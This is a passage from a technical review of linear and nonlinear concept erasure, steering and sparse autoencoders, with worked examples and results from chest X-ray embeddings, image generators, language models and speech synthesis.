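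Gaintseva and colleagues compared plain steering with the covariance-corrected version in SDXL, an image generator, by turning horses into motorcycles. They used strength 2, which flips each component to its mirror image. Both methods replaced the horses about equally well, but plain steering changed pictures of cows more, with a distance of 42.7 from the unsteered pictures against 25.2 for the corrected version. It also changed pictures of dogs and pigs more, but those of legislators slightly less (24.6 against 28.2).

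Both versions also turned requested motorcycles into horses, because a mirror edit works in both directions. MidSteer avoids this by requiring only that the edited activations relate to "horse" as the original ones related to "motorcycle". With MidSteer, the score for how well pictures matched "motorcycle" stayed at 70.7, while the two mirror edits lowered it to about 53. Replacing one voice with another would raise the same problem, because a mirror edit would also alter the replacement speaker's own speech.

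### Keeping a direction that overlaps

Suppose identity lies along u = (1, 0) and emotion along e = (0.6, 0.8). An activation with 3 units of identity and 2 of emotion is then h = 3u + 2e = (4.2, 1.6). A later layer with frozen weights measures emotion by taking the dot product with e.

| Edit | Activation | Emotion reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4.2, 1.6) | 3.8 |
| Orthogonal removal of u | (0, 1.6) | 1.28 |
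| Oblique projection that keeps e | (1.2, 1.6) | 2 |

Before the edit, identity contributes 1.8 to the reading. Orthogonal removal deletes everything along u, including the part that comes from emotion, so the reading drops to 1.28. An oblique projection also moves the activation along u, but only as far as the line through e. Its matrix has rows (0, 0.75) and (0, 1), and it sends u to zero and leaves e unchanged. The reading is then 2, the same as it would be without identity.

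The result still extends 1.2 units along u, entirely because of emotion. Those units carry information about identity only if emotion does, although the simpler accounting in the background section would count them as leftover identity.

We can therefore handle overlapping directions if we know both, and LEACE sometimes works without e. If identity and emotion vary independently around zero, and nothing else varies, w is proportional to (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to e. It measures exactly 3 units of identity in h, so LEACE produces the oblique projection without any emotion labels.

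This stops working when the attributes are correlated. If the target speaker is angrier than other people, δ contains some of e, and LEACE removes emotion along with identity. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition to deal with this. Their method, now usually called SPLINCE, looks for the map with the smallest change that satisfies

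P·Cov(X, Z) = 0 and P·Cov(X, Y) = Cov(X, Y)

where Y is the attribute to preserve. This is the oblique projection from the example, except that it estimates both directions from labelled data. A solution exists unless the two covariances point along the same line. If they nearly do, the solution can be violent. With e = (0.96, 0.28), for instance, the projection would turn one unit of noise at right angles to u into about 3.6 units.

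### Frozen and retrained readers

A linear reader trained from scratch on the edited activations would give the same output whichever of these projections was used. In the example, reading along (0, 1.25) gives 2 after either edit. Holstege and colleagues prove that this holds for all projections that remove the same directions, provided the new reader is trained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). An invertible linear map connects the two sets of edited activations, so a linear reader can extract the same information from both.

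Steering a generator is different because its later layers keep the weights they had before the edit. A freshly trained probe can therefore miss damage that the edit would cause in the generator.

Holstege and colleagues tested frozen readers by editing the last layer of several Llama language models. They wanted to remove stereotypes about professions, such as the assumption that a plumber is a man, and keep facts, such as that a waitress is a woman. The table gives the factor by which each additional point on a stereotype or factual score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she". A factor of 1 means the score has no influence.

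| Edit | Llama 2 7B, stereotype | Llama 2 7B, fact | Llama 3 8B, stereotype | Llama 3 8B, fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Orthogonal removal | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three edits remove most of the stereotype, but orthogonal removal damages the influence of the facts far more than the other two. SPLINCE keeps more of that influence than LEACE, but leaves it too strong in Llama 2 and too weak in Llama 3. So preserving an attribute's covariance doesn't necessarily preserve its effect on the output.

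A test on photographs suggests one way overshooting can happen. Holstege and colleagues erased smiling from the raw pixels of faces while preserving glasses, in a sample where the two labels agreed 90 per cent of the time. SPLINCE tended to darken the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lighten it for people without, apparently exaggerating the remaining evidence of glasses to compensate for what it had removed.

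SPLINCE also sometimes fails in the middle layers, where most steering takes place. For a voice, it would need labels for every attribute to be preserved, and it would protect only those attributes.

### Tubes and collapsed lungs

Hospitals increasingly share embeddings of medical images instead of the images, because embeddings are smaller and take less computation to use. A recipient can use them to train a simple detector for one condition, but may also be able to infer information the hospital didn't mean to disclose. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. The attribute to preserve is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The target attribute is a chest tube, which doctors often insert to treat pneumothorax, so it reveals part of a patient's treatment history.

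The two usually occur together:

| | Tube | No tube | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,253 | 1,943 | 3,196 |
| No pneumothorax | 170 | 15,871 | 16,041 |
| Total | 1,423 | 17,814 | 19,237 |

A pneumothorax appears in 88 per cent of the images with a tube (1,253/1,423) and 11 per cent of those without one (1,943/17,814). He and colleagues use the difference, 0.77, as their measure of association. This measure is 0 when the attributes are unrelated and 1 when they always match.

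The diagnosis alone therefore predicts the tube well. Guessing "tube" whenever there is a pneumothorax gives an AUC of 0.5 + 0.77/2, or 0.886. Anyone who can recognise the diagnosis from a release can make this guess, so it makes sense to ask what the embedding reveals about the tube beyond what the diagnosis does.

### Why both kinds of erasure cannot hold

Erasing the tube could mean two things. Population-wide erasure makes the average embedding the same for patients with and without a tube. Erasure within each diagnosis makes those averages the same among patients with a pneumothorax, and also among patients without one. Suppose that an edit achieves both, and take any linear score of the edited embedding, such as the output of a pneumothorax detector:

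1. Within each diagnosis, the tube makes no difference to the average score. Call this average g₁ for patients with a pneumothorax and g₀ for those without.
2. Patients with a tube have an average score of 0.88g₁ + 0.12g₀.
3. Patients without a tube have an average score of 0.11g₁ + 0.89g₀.
4. The difference between these two averages is 0.77(g₁ − g₀).
5. Population-wide erasure requires this difference to be zero, so g₁ = g₀.

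This holds for every linear score, so the average embedding is the same for both diagnoses. Belrose and colleagues proved that when these averages are equal, no linear detector can beat a constant guess. Only the 0.77 is specific to this hospital, and the argument works for any nonzero association.

Equalising the scores of patients with and without a tube can cause new errors even if the diagnosis survives. Suppose a detector gives an average score of 10 to patients with a pneumothorax and 0 to the others, whether or not they have a tube. Patients with a tube then average 8.8, and those without average 1.1. One way to equalise these averages is to subtract 7.7 from the score of everyone with a tube. A treated pneumothorax now scores 2.3 on average while an untreated one still scores 10, so the detector tends to miss treated patients. Among patients with the same diagnosis, it is also now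 easy to tell from this score who has a tube, which was impossible before the edit.

A more powerful eraser can't avoid this problem. He and colleagues show that the same argument applies to whole distributions as well as averages. If an embedding is statistically independent of the tube, both overall and within each diagnosis, no score computed from it can help predict the diagnosis.

Population-wide erasure can fail within groups even when the attributes are unrelated. For example, diagnosis and tube could be independent coin tosses, with an embedding that records only whether they match. The embedding alone would carry no information about the tube, but anyone who also knew the diagnosis could work out whether a tube was present.

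### What population-wide erasure does to the X-rays

He and colleagues' main test uses RAD-DINO, a network trained on other collections of chest X-rays, which turns each image into 768 numbers. They fitted the erasers on one group of patients, trained attackers on a second and tested on a third. An attacker tries to detect the tube, and in the within-diagnosis tests it also knows the diagnosis. TC-LEACE, their own method, erases the tube within each diagnosis. The scores are AUCs:

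| Test | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear detector | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, nonlinear detector | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

LEACE lowers the linear detector's score by 0.176. About three-quarters of this loss comes from comparisons between a patient with a tube and a patient without one, as expected from the argument. Before the edit, the detector's score for distinguishing treated cases from images with neither condition was 0.063 higher than for untreated cases, probably because it used the tube as a shortcut. After LEACE, the score for treated cases was 0.194 lower than for untreated cases.

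It's possible to estimate this cost in advance. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in every group, and the detector separates the diagnoses equally well with and without a tube, the AUC for treated cases against images with neither condition becomes

Φ((1 − 0.77)·Δ/√2)

where Δ is the separation in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The unedited detector scored 0.886 on untreated cases, so Δ/√2 is about 1.21 and the formula gives 0.61. The measured value was also about 0.61. The close match is partly luck, because He and colleagues' own prediction for all comparisons between patients with and without a tube was a loss of 0.146, and the actual loss was 0.128.

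The nonlinear detector lost only 0.021, so most of the information about the diagnosis is still in the embedding, in a form that linear detectors can't use.

LEACE also passes the usual privacy checks, even though the embedding still reveals something about the tube beyond the diagnosis. On the data used to fit the eraser, a linear probe for the tube scores exactly 0.5, as LEACE guarantees. On new patients, the best attacker scores 0.804 from the embedding alone, less than the 0.886 available from the diagnosis. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the attacker still scores 0.771. The equivalent check for a steered voice would compare the target speaker with other people only on clips in the same mood.

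Another method proposed for medical embeddings does worse than no edit. It subtracts the average effect of having a tube from the embedding of every patient who has one. Among patients with the same diagnosis, this raised a nonlinear attacker's score from 0.877 to 0.944 with RAD-DINO embeddings, and from 0.803 to 0.946 with BiomedCLIP, another medical network.

This happens because most patients with a tube also have a pneumothorax, so the average effect of a tube includes much of the effect of a pneumothorax. Subtracting that average moves the embeddings of patients with tubes away from those of others with the same diagnosis, often further than the tube had moved them. Steering carries the same risk if it subtracts a fixed vector from only one group's clips and the vector contains a correlated attribute.

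### Erasing within each diagnosis

TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE) preserves the link between tube and diagnosis. It computes the covariance between embedding and tube separately for patients with and without a pneumothorax, then applies LEACE to both covariances at once, which removes up to two directions instead of one. Labels for both attributes are needed to fit the map, but not to apply it to a new image.

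This cuts the damage to the linear detector by three-quarters, from 0.176 to 0.042. The detector also improves on comparisons that involve no tubes, from 0.808 with LEACE to 0.854, so the gain does not come only from getting its shortcut back. Within a diagnosis, the best attacker does about as well as after LEACE.

The drawback of TC-LEACE is that the tube can still be predicted as well as the diagnosis allows. About 39 per cent of patients with a pneumothorax have a tube, compared with 1 per cent of the others, so anyone who can detect the diagnosis can use it to guess whether a tube is present. The best attacker's score from the embedding alone is therefore higher after TC-LEACE (0.857) than after LEACE (0.804). A privacy check that ignored the diagnosis would wrongly rate TC-LEACE as leakier.

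TC-LEACE also doesn't solve the privacy problem. An AUC of 0.767 within a diagnosis is far above chance. The linear attacker still scores 0.624, and the method is guaranteed to stop linear attacks only on the data used for fitting. Only 170 images show a tube without a pneumothorax, and about 100 of them were available for estimating a direction in 768 dimensions, so the estimate is very noisy.

In a follow-up test, He and colleagues included the embeddings due for release in the fitting data, which a hospital could do if it had labels for all of them:

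| Attacker | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, patients without pneumothorax | 0.564 | 0.502 |
| Linear, patients with pneumothorax | 0.530 | 0.483 |
| Nonlinear, within a diagnosis | 0.740 | 0.655 |

TC-LEACE now reduces linear attacks to about chance. LEACE doesn't, even though its guarantee now covers these patients. This is because erasing the target across the whole population has to leave a trace of it somewhere if the diagnosis is preserved. TC-LEACE is also more effective against the nonlinear attacker, although its guarantee doesn't cover such attackers.

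The right kind of erasure depends on the purpose of the edit. Suppose an opt-out speaker is usually angry. Population-wide erasure would have to tone down or otherwise distort that anger so that it no longer helped identify the speaker. Erasure within each emotion could keep the anger, but it would still be a clue to the speaker's identity. Someone worried about voice cloning would presumably accept that, since many other people sound angry, but someone trying to stay anonymous might not.

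### Weaker associations

The chest X-ray experiment tested only one pair of attributes at one hospital. To see how the results depend on the association between attributes, He and colleagues repeated the experiment on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as smiling, glasses and heavy make-up. They used four image networks and 85 pairs of attributes, with associations between 0 and 0.684.

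The advantage of TC-LEACE depended heavily on how strongly the target and wanted attributes were associated. For the third of pairs with the strongest associations, the linear detector's loss on comparisons between people with and without the target attribute was 0.031 to 0.039 under LEACE, and TC-LEACE removed about two-thirds of that. For the middle third, TC-LEACE made almost no difference. For the weakest third, it was very slightly worse, which makes sense because it can remove two directions where LEACE removes one, and there is little correlation to preserve.

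Averaged over all 85 pairs, the improvement was no longer statistically significant after He and colleagues applied their planned correction for multiple tests. This doesn't undermine the result for strong associations, but it means TC-LEACE is a poor default when the attributes are barely related.

The loss caused by LEACE was easy to predict. An estimate from the unedited embeddings explained 92 to 96 per cent of its variation between pairs. A similar calculation before steering could show whether a voice and an emotion are too closely associated in the data for population-wide erasure.

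Nonlinear attackers recovered most attributes in these photographs too. After LEACE, linear attackers scored only 0.54 to 0.55 on new images, but a small neural network scored 0.86 to 0.90 from the same embeddings. A steered generator is also nonlinear, so if its later layers can use the attribute in this form, erasing the linear trace in one layer may not remove the attribute from the output.

### Preserving concepts in image generators

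*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies overlap in image generators, where the edit permanently changes the weights. An earlier method, Unified Concept Editing (UCE), changes a weight matrix so that the embedding c of an unwanted concept produces roughly the output of a neutral one. It uses least squares to balance this aim against keeping the outputs for a list of preserved concepts close to the originals.

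They prove a lower bound on the side effects. If a preserved concept p overlaps with c by a fraction λ, after a whitening step based on all the listed concepts, the change ΔW to the weights satisfies

‖ΔW p‖ ≥ λ‖ΔW c‖

An overlap of 0.3 would therefore disturb the preserved concept at least 30 per cent as much as the unwanted one. But if no listed concept is a combination of the others, whitening makes them all perpendicular, so λ is zero and the bound no longer implies any disturbance. As in the two-dimensional example, overlap between known directions need not cause harm as long as the directions are independent.

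Zhang and colleagues strictly require preservation, ΔW p = 0, for every concept on the list. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, erasing one of ten objects lowered a classifier's accuracy on the other nine by 2.4 percentage points on average, compared with 6.7 for UCE. In FLUX, which uses flow matching as F5-TTS does, the drop was 0.6 points compared with 2.2. Their method also erased the target objects more completely.

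The drop occurs despite the exact guarantee. Zhang and colleagues explain that Stable Diffusion adds information about each word's position to its embedding, so the vectors that reach the edited weights differ slightly from those on the list. Attention then mixes the words together. An attribute preserved exactly at one point in a network may therefore not survive in the output.

### Nonlinear erasure

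In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) try to remove the traces of an attribute that linear methods leave behind. They train an encoder that turns an activation x into a new vector z, and a decoder that reconstructs x from z and the attribute's label. The loss penalises reconstruction errors and any statistical dependence between z and the attribute. Because the decoder receives the label separately, z doesn't need to contain it.

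If the reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of the attribute, then z contains everything in x except the attribute, and no reader can recover the attribute from z. The proof assumes that x comes from two independent sources, the attribute and everything else, and that different combinations of the two produce different activations. Training on a finite sample doesn't guarantee either perfect reconstruction or independence between z and the attribute.

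Simai and colleagues used the method to erase gender from embeddings of short biographies, then tested whether the person's profession could still be predicted. After erasure, gender could be predicted with about 56 per cent accuracy, roughly chance for these data, while a classifier still identified the right profession out of 28 about 74 per cent of the time. At the same level of erasure, the best earlier nonlinear method reached about 61 per cent on profession, even though it used profession labels.

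Profession and gender aren't independent, though, so the X-ray argument applies here too. Nurses are more often women, so if the erasure is complete but the embedding still shows whether someone is a nurse, some trace of gender must remain either within the nurses' embeddings or within everyone else's.

Simai and colleagues tested what happens when the attribute being erased is not independent of the information to be kept. They used artificial data with three hidden numbers and an attribute that depended on the first. As they strengthened the dependence, a probe for the attribute stayed at chance and the other two numbers remained almost perfectly readable, but the first gradually disappeared. A voice eraser of this kind would presumably keep the words but lose any part of the delivery that identifies the speaker.

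The new vector z can't be used directly for steering, because a frozen generator needs activations of the original kind. So Simai and colleagues decode z twice, once with the unwanted label and once with the wanted one, and add the difference to the original activation. This replaces one value of the attribute with another, so applying it to a voice would require choosing a replacement.

The method also reduced toxicity in text from Qwen2.5-7B, a language model. At a strength where each method kept the text about equally on topic, toxicity fell from 0.163 to 0.074. Two simpler linear methods reached 0.076 and 0.078, with slightly less fluent text. This advantage over linear methods is much smaller than the gap between linear and nonlinear attackers on the photographs might suggest.

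## Separating the attributes first: sparse autoencoders and the limits of disentanglement

The edits described so far act on activations that mix voice, emotion and words. Another approach first splits each activation into separate features, then removes only those that carry the target attribute. It usually uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

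Separating attributes with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) has helped less than one might hope. In speech synthesis, sparse features have steered emotion about as well as a mean-difference vector, and in speech encoders, erasing accent took about 2,000 features. The correct features also can't be determined from unlabelled data alone, so an SAE relies on an assumption that suits some attributes of speech better than others.

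### More features than dimensions

Under superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so some of their directions overlap. Reading one feature then also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is active at the same time. This interference does little harm to the network's performance if overlapping features are rarely active together.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means the first feature is active, and a negative h means the second is. This reading is wrong only when both are active, because h is then 0, just as when neither is. If each feature is active 5 per cent of the time, independently of the other, a decoder that treats positive and negative values separately recovers about 95 per cent of each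 feature's variance, while a linear decoder recovers at most 50 per cent.

Erasing the first feature by projection removal would always set h to zero, which also deletes the second feature. Setting h to zero only when it is positive would remove the first feature and keep the second. In theory, this is the main advantage of splitting an activation into features before editing it.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks arrange features as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons, but says it is unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Speech also meets the sparsity condition only partly. Any given speaker is absent from most recordings, but every voiced frame has some pitch and loudness.

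### What unlabelled recordings cannot settle

Suppose that every recording comes from two independent factors, z₁ for voice and z₂ for emotion, and that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

These also have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is (Var(z₂) − Var(z₁))/2 = 0, and jointly normal factors with zero covariance are independent. A generator that started from u₁ and u₂ could therefore produce exactly the same range of recordings. An algorithm that receives only the recordings can't determine which pair is real. If it returns u₁ and u₂, changing either of them changes both voice and emotion.

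Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove a general version in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many invertible transformations mix every factor with every other and leave the overall distribution unchanged. One can construct such a transformation by stretching each factor into a normal distribution, rotating, and then undoing the stretching. Rotation alone would change some distributions, such as points spread evenly over a square. More data doesn't help identify the original factors, because the distributions are identical.

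They also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets with known true factors. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the good models seemed impossible to identify without labels.

The theorem rules out a method that works for all data, but not one that works for data with a particular structure. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) lists what can make disentanglement possible: explicit supervision, implicit supervision, or assumptions built into the method that match the data. Labels for voice and emotion are explicit supervision. Pairs of recordings in which one actor reads the same sentence calmly and angrily are implicit supervision, and mean-difference steering already uses them. Linear independent component analysis is a classical example of relying on assumptions. If the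 factors are independent, not normally distributed, and combine linearly, they can be recovered except for their order and scale.

SAEs assume that each feature is zero most of the time. If this is true of the voice and emotion features, the data lie mostly along two axes, and a 45-degree rotation would move them onto the diagonals. This distinguishes z from u, but only for attributes that are absent most of the time, unlike a person's usual pitch. Even for sparse features, Shi and colleagues cite an analysis in which SAEs recovered the true features only under stringent conditions.

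### How a sparse autoencoder works

Du, Shi and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, trained an SAE on the language-model part of IndexTTS2, a hybrid speech synthesiser. It processes each activation x, a list of 1,280 numbers, like this:

1. An encoder computes a value for each of 4,096 features, ReLU(W(x − b) + c), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
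2. The SAE keeps the 32 largest values and sets the rest to zero. Call the results z₁ to z₄₀₉₆.
3. A decoder adds up the directions dⱼ of the active features to give the reconstruction x̂ = b + Σ zⱼdⱼ.
4. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².

Other SAEs replace the second step with a penalty on the sum of the feature values. Neither kind needs labels.

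Setting zⱼ to zero suppresses feature j, which amounts to subtracting zⱼdⱼ from the activation. This resembles projection removal, but it does nothing when the feature is inactive. The encoder can also measure a feature along one direction while the decoder removes another, as LEACE does with an attribute. In the example with a single number, an SAE could have one feature for positive values and another for negative ones, so suppressing the positive feature would turn 1 into 0 and leave −1 unchanged.

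An SAE never reconstructs the activation perfectly. In Du and colleagues' SAE, the normalised squared error was 0.129. An operator can add the missing part back after the edit, but it may contain traces of the target attribute. Leaving it out removes any such traces, along with everything else the dictionary missed. The missing part is more than noise, since Shi and colleagues describe tests on language models in which a linear regression could partly predict it from the activation, with an average R² between 0.15 and 0.72.

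### Features that look separate but steer together

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested whether features for known concepts can be steered independently. They generated 382,459 training sentences labelled for tense, grammatical voice (active or passive), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). By repeating positive sentences about science, they made these two labels correlate to varying degrees. They then trained several kinds of SAE on activations from two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and scored the features on labelled sentences:

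- The mean correlation coefficient finds the feature that correlates best with each concept and averages those correlations.
- Disentanglement is high when each feature helps to predict only one concept. It is 1 minus the entropy of the feature's importance across concepts.
- Completeness is high when each concept depends on only one feature.
- Informativeness and explicitness measure whether a classifier can recover the concepts from the features, and how simple that classifier can be.

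The SAEs scored high on every metric except mean correlation and completeness. Most features responded to one concept, but each concept was spread over several features. Probes typically needed about ten features before their performance levelled off. Linear probes trained with labels tracked the concepts better than any SAE until the correlation in the training data reached about 0.9.

For the steering test, Mueller and colleagues set the best feature for a concept to five times its highest activation in training. A probe at the model's last layer then measured how the log-odds of every concept changed. Ignoring the sign of the changes, they defined two scores:

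selectivity = change in the target concept / total change in unrelated concepts

independence = change in a concept from its own feature / total change in it from features for unrelated concepts

The averages were:

| SAE | Correlation in training data | Pythia, independence | Pythia, selectivity | Gemma, independence | Gemma, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
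| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Trained on differences (SSAE) | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Trained on differences (SSAE) | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

The scores look worse than they are because the denominator is the sum of about eight side effects. A selectivity of 0.84 means that a typical side effect is about 15 per cent as large as the intended one, and 0.25 means about half as large. Edits with side effects of this size are still far from clean. Correlated training data don't explain the low selectivity, since raising the correlation made Top-K features less selective in Pythia but more selective in Gemma.

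A poor choice of feature does not explain the lack of selectivity either. A feature that detects a concept in the input may not control it in the output, so Mueller and colleagues also chose features by their estimated effect on the output. The effects became larger but slightly less selective.

A small example shows how high scores and poor steering can go together. Let positive sentiment lie along (1, 0) and science along (0.6, 0.8). An encoder can recover both amounts exactly from an activation (x₁, x₂), as x₁ − 0.75x₂ and 1.25x₂, so each feature correlates perfectly with its own concept. But suppose that a later layer measures each concept by a plain dot product with its direction:

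| Edit | Change in sentiment reading | Change in science reading |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the sentiment feature by 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Raise the science feature by 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Raise both by 5 | 8 | 8 |

The correlation scores measure how the encoder represents an activation, but steering depends on how the decoder's directions affect the rest of the network.

The last row also matches another result from Mueller and colleagues. When they steered two features at once, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. Effects always add this way in a linear system, however badly the concepts are entangled. Additivity makes side effects predictable, and perhaps possible to cancel, but not necessarily small.

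Steering at five times the highest natural activation may have exaggerated the side effects, and a change in a probe's reading is not necessarily a change in the text. Even so, suppressing a voice feature that passes every correlation test could still change the emotion.

### Six features for an emotion

Du and colleagues trained their SAE on 56,000 generated utterances, which combined 400 texts, seven emotions and 20 voices. To find features for an emotion, they compared emotional utterances with neutral ones that had the same text and voice:

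score of feature j = share of emotional utterances in which j is active at least once − the same share for neutral utterances

They kept the six highest-scoring features for each emotion. All six for anger scored 1, meaning they were active in every angry utterance and no neutral one, and no feature was selected for more than one emotion. This separation is impressive, but IndexTTS2 takes its emotion from a separate style clip, and the paper doesn't report how many such clips it used. If all the anger came from a few clips, some features may detect those clips instead of anger.

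Du and colleagues induce an emotion by adding a constant α to each of the six features at every step, and suppress it by using a negative α. Because the decoder is linear, this adds the same vector, α(d₁ + … + d₆), to every activation. The edit therefore still steers along a single direction, built from six selected features. It also loses an SAE's main advantage, because it changes an activation even when the features are inactive.

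The table compares this vector with the ordinary mean difference, here called dense. Emotion similarity is to the target emotion when inducing and to neutral speech when suppressing:

| Edit | Emotion similarity, dense | Emotion similarity, sparse | SIM, dense | SIM, sparse | WER, dense (%) | WER, sparse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induce anger | 0.910 | 0.912 | 0.552 | 0.569 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
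| Induce happiness | 0.879 | 0.885 | 0.495 | 0.515 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Induce sadness | 0.876 | 0.880 | 0.516 | 0.481 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Suppress anger | 0.915 | 0.939 | 0.392 | 0.374 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Suppress happiness | 0.920 | 0.924 | 0.379 | 0.301 | 1.48 | 2.31 |
| Suppress sadness | 0.933 | 0.941 | 0.436 | 0.441 | 1.63 | 0.80 |

The sparse vector has slightly higher emotion similarity in every row. When inducing emotions, it has the same average speaker similarity and a somewhat lower word error rate. When suppressing them, which is closer to removing a voice, it has lower average speaker similarity (0.37 against 0.40) and about the same word error rate.

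These differences in emotion similarity are hard to trust, because steering with six random features scored 0.892 for anger, only 0.02 below steering with the selected ones. But when 20 listeners rated how accurately the speech expressed all three emotions, they gave the random features 1.82 out of 5, the dense vector 3.10 and the sparse vector 3.22. Selecting the features clearly matters, but with so few listeners, the gap between dense and sparse is too small to be strong evidence that the sparse vector is better.

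It is also unclear how much steering changes the speaker's voice, because Du and colleagues give no speaker similarity for comparable speech without steering. Suppression with random features gave similarities between 0.34 and 0.43, so the low scores in the bottom half of the table may have little to do with emotion.

At high strength, the sparse vector had a word error rate of 0.57 per cent and the dense one 2.86 per cent. The paper doesn't report how much emotion each vector produced at that setting, so the sparse vector may have had fewer errors only because its effect was weaker.

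The sparse vector does let users choose which features to include. Raising one of the emotion-related features increased average pitch from 168 to 191 Hz and loudness by 16 per cent, with no significant change in duration. Someone who wanted to keep a speaker's usual pitch could leave that feature out, which isn't possible with a single mean-difference vector. Du and colleagues didn't test this, though it would be an easy experiment.

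### When an attribute occupies thousands of features

Inducing an emotion may take only a few features, but removing an attribute requires finding every feature that carries it. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 6,144 features on the speech encoders Whisper and HuBERT. They had to delete about 2,000 features to erase accent information completely. In recordings of people saying letters of the alphabet, deleting 1,152 features (19 per cent) almost entirely erased the letter "A", while the other vowels stayed recognisable until more than 27 per cent were deleted. The erasure was therefore selective, but only within a narrow range. The researchers note that removing a concept such as gender from a text model can take only tens of features.

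A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily help. When Du and colleagues trained an SAE with 10,240 features, the reconstruction error fell, but the SAE split emotion across more features. Shi and colleagues describe an artificial case where the data have only two true features, but a random dictionary of 1,000 features scores better on the training objective than the best two-feature dictionary.

Training for sparsity can also produce a feature that misses part of an attribute. Suppose that people shout only when they are angry, and that anger and shouting have separate directions. A dictionary that matches these directions needs two active features for a shouted clip. A dictionary with one feature for calm-voiced anger and another for angry shouting needs only one and reconstructs the clip equally well, so training favours it. Suppressing the calm-voiced anger feature then leaves the anger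 in shouted speech untouched. Shi and colleagues call this absorption and describe an example in Gemma-2-2B, where a feature for words beginning with S was inactive on "short" because a feature for that word was active instead.

Comparisons of SAEs with simpler methods have given mixed results. Aparin and colleagues used 100 SAE features to stop Whisper from detecting speech in recordings that contain none. False detections fell from 37 to about 12 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for a dense vector. WER on real speech was similar (5.5 against 5.3 per cent). But the two edits weren't matched in strength, and tripling the strength of the sparse edit raised WER to 98.4 per cent. In the language-model tests that Shi and colleagues review, SAEs generally did worse than mean differences and probes. On one editing benchmark, SAEs whose directions had stayed random or close to their random starting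 points scored 0.73, while fully trained ones scored 0.72.

### Dividing the dictionary with labels

Labels might separate the attributes if sparsity alone doesn't. *Disentangling Linguistic and Paralinguistic Information with Routed Sparse Autoencoders* (Guta, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides an SAE's 5,120 features into one group for words and another for speaker, emotion and prosody. Training rewards the SAE when classifiers can predict a group's own attributes from its features, and penalizes it when adversarial classifiers can predict the other group's attributes from them.

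They tested this on SPEAR, a speech encoder, with audiobook recordings of 251 speakers. New probes then tried to read speech sounds and speakers from the word group:

| Training | Phone error rate (%) | Speaker accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 4.75 | 99.8 |
| All adversaries except the one for speakers | 5.00 | 99.8 |
| All adversaries | 8.94 | 0.6 |

Labels for the wanted attributes did not remove any speaker information. The speaker adversary reduced accuracy at identifying the speaker almost to chance (0.4 per cent), but errors on speech sounds nearly doubled. The squared reconstruction error was 0.163, compared with 0.066 for an SAE trained only to reconstruct.

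The separation was much weaker in podcasts. A probe on the word group still identified 32 per cent of speakers from among 700. It also recognised emotion with an average recall of 60 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for a probe on all the features.

Guta and colleagues also combined one person's word features with a second person's remaining features. Probes on the combined features recovered the first person's speech sounds 99 per cent of the time and identified the second person as the speaker 97 per cent of the time. They tested only the encoder's features and did not generate audio, so the test doesn't show how such a swap would sound.

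This swap would also replace the person's emotion, because emotion and prosody are in the same group as speaker identity. Removing a voice while keeping the emotion, as TruS attempts, would require dividing that group again, with an adversary to remove speaker identity from the emotion features. This would probably lose some of the emotion, since separating speakers from speech sounds also lost information, and those are easier to tell apart.

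## Side effects across many behaviours in language models

The speech experiments, including those on TruS, checked only a few preserved attributes. The sparse-autoencoder experiments tracked a handful of concepts, and even those could not be steered independently. Language models allow a much broader search for side effects, because a second model can rate each answer for dozens of behaviours.

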